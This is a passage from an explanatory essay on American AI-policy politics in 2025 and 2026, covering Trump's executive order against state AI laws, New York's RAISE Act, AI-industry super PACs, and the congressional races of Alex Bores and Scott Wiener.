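The draft executive order singled out SB 53, calling it "complex and burdensome" and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. It blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Five weeks earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic on social media of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The wording is so close that the drafters had almost certainly read his post, and the draft gave his office a role in nearly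 every section. The draft's version of the accusation no longer mentioned effective altruism, and it did not name Anthropic or any donor.

Trump signed the final version, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December. It dropped the draft's passage about regulatory capture and its references to California and catastrophic risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) compared the two texts and noted that Colorado was the only state still mentioned.

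| Subject | Leaked draft, 19 November | Signed order, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| California | Criticises SB 53's disclosure and reporting rules | Not named |
| Catastrophic risk | A "purely speculative suspicion" | Not mentioned |
| Supporters of state laws | Accused of a "regulatory capture strategy" | Not mentioned |
| Colorado | Criticises its law on algorithmic discrimination | Criticises the same law |
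| Start-ups | Not mentioned | Said to suffer most from differing state laws |
| Reach of state laws | The strictest states dictate national policy | Some laws regulate beyond state borders |
| Limits on the federal law to be proposed | None | Must spare state laws on child safety, data centres and government use of AI |

The administration has not explained the changes. Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders had objected to federal preemption, and the new exception for child safety laws looks like an attempt to placate Republicans like them. Lawyers may also have wanted to remove sentences that a court could read as hostility to one state. Or someone may have worried that calling catastrophic risk speculative would embarrass the president if a catastrophe happened. Colorado's law was also an easier target, since the state's Democratic governor disliked it enough to support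 federal preemption.

The signed order no longer named SB 53, but the law was still at risk. The order still told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and still asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. Bullock, writing about the draft, presumed that the reporting-standard clause was aimed at transparency laws like SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He also thought the commission had no clear authority to adopt such a standard, because nothing in the law that created the commission covers AI development.

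The order relied mainly on a Justice Department task force that would sue states over their AI laws, partly on the ground that the laws burden interstate commerce. a16z had made this argument to Wiener in its August 2024 letter and published a longer version in September 2025, which Transformer and Bullock both recognised in the draft. The part of the 2024 campaign that gained legal force was therefore an argument from a16z's lawyers. Bullock considers it a bad argument because the Supreme Court held in a 2023 case about pork that a state law generally survives unless it discriminates against businesses from other states, and SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco. Bullock's employer, the research group LawAI, has roots in effective altruism, but readers can check his argument against the decision.

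An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Trump's did not claim to. Much of its leverage came from threatening states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of broadband funds not meant for building networks. Bullock put the total at stake nationwide at more than $21 billion. He thought states might win in court, but that the prospect of years of delay could scare some out of passing laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in MLex's *AI group blasts leaked draft White House order* (2025), called the plan "obvious overreach" because Congress had rejected the same idea by 99 votes to 1.

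When Trump announced the order, he complained in a post that companies would otherwise need "50 Approvals" for each new step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025). He did not mention effective altruists, Anthropic or California.

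## 2026: election spending and renewed attempts at preemption

Eight days after Trump signed his order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, nevertheless signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a safety law for the most advanced models. Its sponsors were two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The version the legislature had passed in June 2025 borrowed a good deal from SB 1047. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 had set its fines as percentages, which would have produced the same amounts for a model just over its threshold.

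Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of this with the text of SB 53. The compromise removed the ban on release and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law uses SB 53's thresholds and much the same definition of catastrophic risk. It is stricter than California's law in a few places. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator, funded by fees on the largest developers, will enforce the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported it.

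### What a national law would displace

On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department announced the task force that Trump had ordered to challenge state AI laws in court. Lawyers thought the RAISE Act, like SB 53, was open to challenge over compelled speech and interstate commerce. Trump's order had also called for a federal law preempting state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety, but neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 fits any of the exceptions. As in 2025, the case for displacing the two laws did not depend on who had written or funded them.

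Wiener attacked the administration's position at a conference in Washington on 9 February. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he called it absurd for the federal government to pass no AI rules while telling the states not to pass any. He was open to a national law, however, and thought SB 53 would make a good standard. His platform for Congress, which Mission Local (2026) published in May, proposed adopting it nationally.

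By 2026, many people on both sides wanted a national law but disagreed about its contents. OpenAI held that only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic wanted stricter rules and supported California's and New York's efforts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The administration's allies were also divided. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, the nonprofit Build American AI promoted the kind of federal framework OpenAI and a16z preferred, while another nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, existed to support the Trump administration's version.

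California meanwhile continued to legislate on AI. In February, Wiener said that outside audits, which he had dropped from SB 53, might return under the state's next governor. In September, Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems and how the state should approve and register those auditors.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Supporters of a single national approach also tried to elect a Congress that would adopt one. In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate removed the moratorium from Trump's budget bill, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with the candidates they support.

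Some of the group's donors had fought SB 1047. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and Ron Conway, an investor who had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, also contributed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Other donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. By June 2026, the Los Angeles Times had counted $100 million tied to a16z alone. OpenAI stressed that it was independent of the group, though the company's head of global policy had reportedly helped conceive it.

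Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry had helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Fairshake spent heavily against a few opponents as a warning to the rest, and talked about whatever moved voters. Leading the Future hired a Fairshake adviser, Josh Vlasto, as co-leader. Leading the Future's ads would discuss the economy or immigration even if that meant leaving out AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

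*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. An affiliate of Leading the Future told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas praised the Republican Chris Gober, whom Leading the Future also backed, as a "MAGA warrior". These partisan appeals left little room for the effective-altruist charge, which would have required explaining to voters that the candidate wanted to regulate AI, what effective altruism was, and why it was bad.

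Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the opposing network, Public First. Carson, who also led Americans for Responsible Innovation, told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to be able to discuss AI without fearing that "the Death Star" would turn up and destroy them. The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, one for Republicans, Defending Our Values, and a third for candidates of both parties. They receive money from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

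Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. By the spring, the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs. Transformer concluded that, given Anthropic's condition, this money must have come from other donors, who remained anonymous. Six people had given to the super PACs directly, so their names appeared in public filings. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and others with links to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community. The largest of these donors, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that routing other donations through the nonprofit "seems pretty standard".

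Using a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors is standard, and Leading the Future has one too. But at that point only Public First was using such a nonprofit to fund super PACs, which is awkward for a group whose main demand is that AI companies disclose more. In 2024 there was no public record of Open Philanthropy funding SB 1047's sponsor. By 2026, some people connected with effective altruism were openly paying for political advertising, and others may have been doing so anonymously. Critics therefore had better evidence for the effective-altruist charge than Ball had.

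The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, about two-fifths of it on a single district in Manhattan, and then largely stopped. HR NEWS relays the $50.7 million figure from an analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which The Intercept published five days before the election. By then, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge attributes the retreat to a backlash in both parties.

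### Alex Bores

Bores, who had worked at Palantir before entering politics, announced his campaign for New York's 12th congressional district while the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature. He made AI safety the centre of his campaign. Bores wrote in *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, that he learned in November 2025 that Leading the Future had chosen him as its main target. Three weeks later the group said it would spend $10 million or more against him. He said its founders wanted to "make an example" of him.

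Effective altruists supported Alex Bores publicly, and an opponent looking for a connection to the movement could have found it with a web search. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Leading the Future as the child of "an unholy matrimony between big tech and the darkest corners of the DC swamp". A commenter on another post there, *Consider donating to Alex Bores*, praised him as one of the few politicians who cared about existential risk from AI and said he had "great EA-minded staff around him". That post's author had noted that he was not speaking for the movement as a whole.

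Leading the Future led with an ad telling voters that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech", as quoted in Wright's *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* (2026). The claim rested on Bores's former job at Palantir, which works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency carrying out Trump's deportations. Bores replied that he had quit Palantir over its work for ICE, and sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. The ad was strange coming from a group that Palantir's co-founder had helped to fund. Vlasto explained in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that the subject would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that his group would run whatever campaign was most effective.

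Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* lists two further lines of attack: donations from Palantir employees and support from rival super PACs. The attack over super PAC support seems to be the closest the advertising came to the effective-altruist charge, since both use the people who pay to promote a politician as a reason to distrust him. But Bores's largest outside supporter was a network associated with Anthropic, and an ad could criticize that support without mentioning effective altruism.

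| Spender | Backers | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | a16z, the Brockmans, Perplexity and others | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First network | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |
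| Michael Bloomberg | Former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

On 23 June Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, 39 per cent to 35 with most votes counted. The AI safety groups had spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, although Bloomberg's money made the two sides about even. Lasher also had the endorsements of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who was his mentor, and of Hochul, for whom he had been director of policy.

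Nothing suggests that attacks on Bores's donors decided the result. He gained ground while the ads were running. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, while polls in May had him either ahead or no more than four points behind. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put his chance of winning at 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent on the day before the vote. These gains do not show that the ads failed, because Bores's allies were spending heavily over the same months and the attacks also brought him sympathetic press coverage. Separating these effects would have required showing different ads to similar voters, and nobody has published such an experiment on this race.

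Lasher thanked neither side in his victory speech and said he would not take his cues from "the two big AI companies" on protecting children, jobs or the environment. He evidently thought his voters saw the contest as a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Scott Wiener

Wiener announced in October 2025 that he was running for the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was about to give up. *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, an appeal published the same day, asked people worried about AI to support him and cited both SB 1047 and SB 53. The writer admitted that people in AI safety disagreed about whether SB 1047 had done more good than harm. Some thought it had provoked the technology industry into opposing any safety law. Others thought its provisions had survived as ideas and shaped the RAISE Act. The New York legislature's June text of that act gives the second view some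 support.

Employees of AI companies gave directly to Wiener. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that by the end of March 2026 Anthropic employees had made 302 political donations worth more than $880,000, and that Wiener and Bores were among the candidates they favoured. The average gift was about $2,900, close to the individual limit of $3,500 per candidate per election. Transformer suggested that effective altruism might partly explain this, since the movement encourages people to give where they expect their money to make the most difference. Anthropic said its employees gave as private citizens.

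Wiener came first in the June primary. With about half the votes counted, SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026) reported him at 41.3 per cent and Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors whom Pelosi had endorsed in May, at 28.6 per cent. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but when she endorsed Chan she talked about health care, education and labour, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

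Leading the Future did not campaign against Wiener in the primary. As of late June, Bores was the only candidate it had opposed anywhere. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, might seem a more obvious target than Bores, who wrote a milder law in New York. Perhaps the group thought Wiener was too strong to beat, and a failed attack would not have frightened anyone.

Chan, by contrast, attacked Wiener for having AI money behind him. In August, Wiener's campaign put up a chatbot, built with Anthropic's technology, that parodied her as an AI trained to say no to everything. Her spokesman, Ian Krager, responded that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI" (Gazetteer SF, *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener's newest tactic*). On 13 October, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Public First Action was spending another $3 million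 to support him.

Chan brought it up at a debate the same night. *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chan asked how people could trust Wiener to regulate AI "with integrity, and not just placate the industry". Wiener answered that he was the "only candidate" who had regulated AI.

In 2024 Wiener's critics said he was helping a movement that wanted to hold the AI industry back. In 2026 his opponent said he would be too soft on the industry, partly because of money from some of the same circle. The two accusations are hard to reconcile, though they can both assume that Public First's donors expect something from the politicians they support. Chan's question about the group was fair, since it would not name most of its donors. However, the order of events favours Wiener. He wrote SB 1047 before this money existed, so donors who wanted what he was already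 doing did not need to buy his support. Anthropic also never endorsed that bill.

Chan conceded on 4 November, the day after the election. Wiener led by 55 per cent to 44 with about 57 per cent of the vote counted, and Chan expected the margin to narrow. Krager had claimed in the summer that Chan's message was closing the gap. Polls at the time put Chan within five points, but they do not show whether AI money was the reason. The Intercept (2026) had also criticised Wiener for opposing taxes on billionaires and large businesses, a position that suited two major donors to a super PAC supporting him. This gave voters another reason to distrust his donors.

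Scott Wiener's victory statement mentioned AI in one clause, in a list with housing, health care and high-speed rail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). A week later, a local news site published Pho's *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (2026), whose headline referred to his backers without suggesting scandal. Pho asked whether a newcomer to the House would have any power over AI policy.

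### What became of the charge

Leading the Future still described a powerful and extreme opponent but was vague about who it was. At its launch, Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, warned of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). In February 2026 a spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the country should not surrender its technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". His wording resembled Krishnan's 2024 complaint about a "minor extremist school of thought". People who had followed the argument over SB 1047 would probably have known whom Hunt meant, but most voters would not.

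Lonsdale instead blamed "crazy populists", complaining on CNBC that their patchwork of state rules would ruin everything. Casado had described nearly the opposite, calling SB 1047 the project of rich donors and an institute who thought they knew better than everyone else. Lonsdale's version fits the politics of 2026 better, because resentment of AI had spread well beyond grant-funded groups. In *Data centres to deepfakes*, Birnbaum and Allison attribute this resentment to electricity bills, data centres and fear for jobs. Pew found that 58 per cent of American adults were worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and politicians cannot easily dismiss a majority view as the belief of a sect.

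Anthropic's spending also gave opponents a simpler accusation, that the company wanted rules that suited its business. Sacks had relied on effective altruism to explain why so many separate organisations wanted similar laws. By 2026 a critic could point instead to a $20 million gift from a company with products to sell. A weakness of this accusation is that OpenAI also supported the RAISE Act, while its president paid for attacks on the man who wrote it. If a company's support made a safety law suspect, that would apply to both sides.

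Leading the Future softened its language as the year went on. In May, when it endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needed regulating, Vlasto told Axios that the group wanted people who believed in "putting the politics and extremes aside" (*Scoop*, 2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that other groups had already urged Democrats to refuse its support, citing harm to children and jobs, and rising costs. After Bores lost, Vlasto said the group would work for a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", rather than celebrating the defeat of a candidate whom effective altruists had backed.
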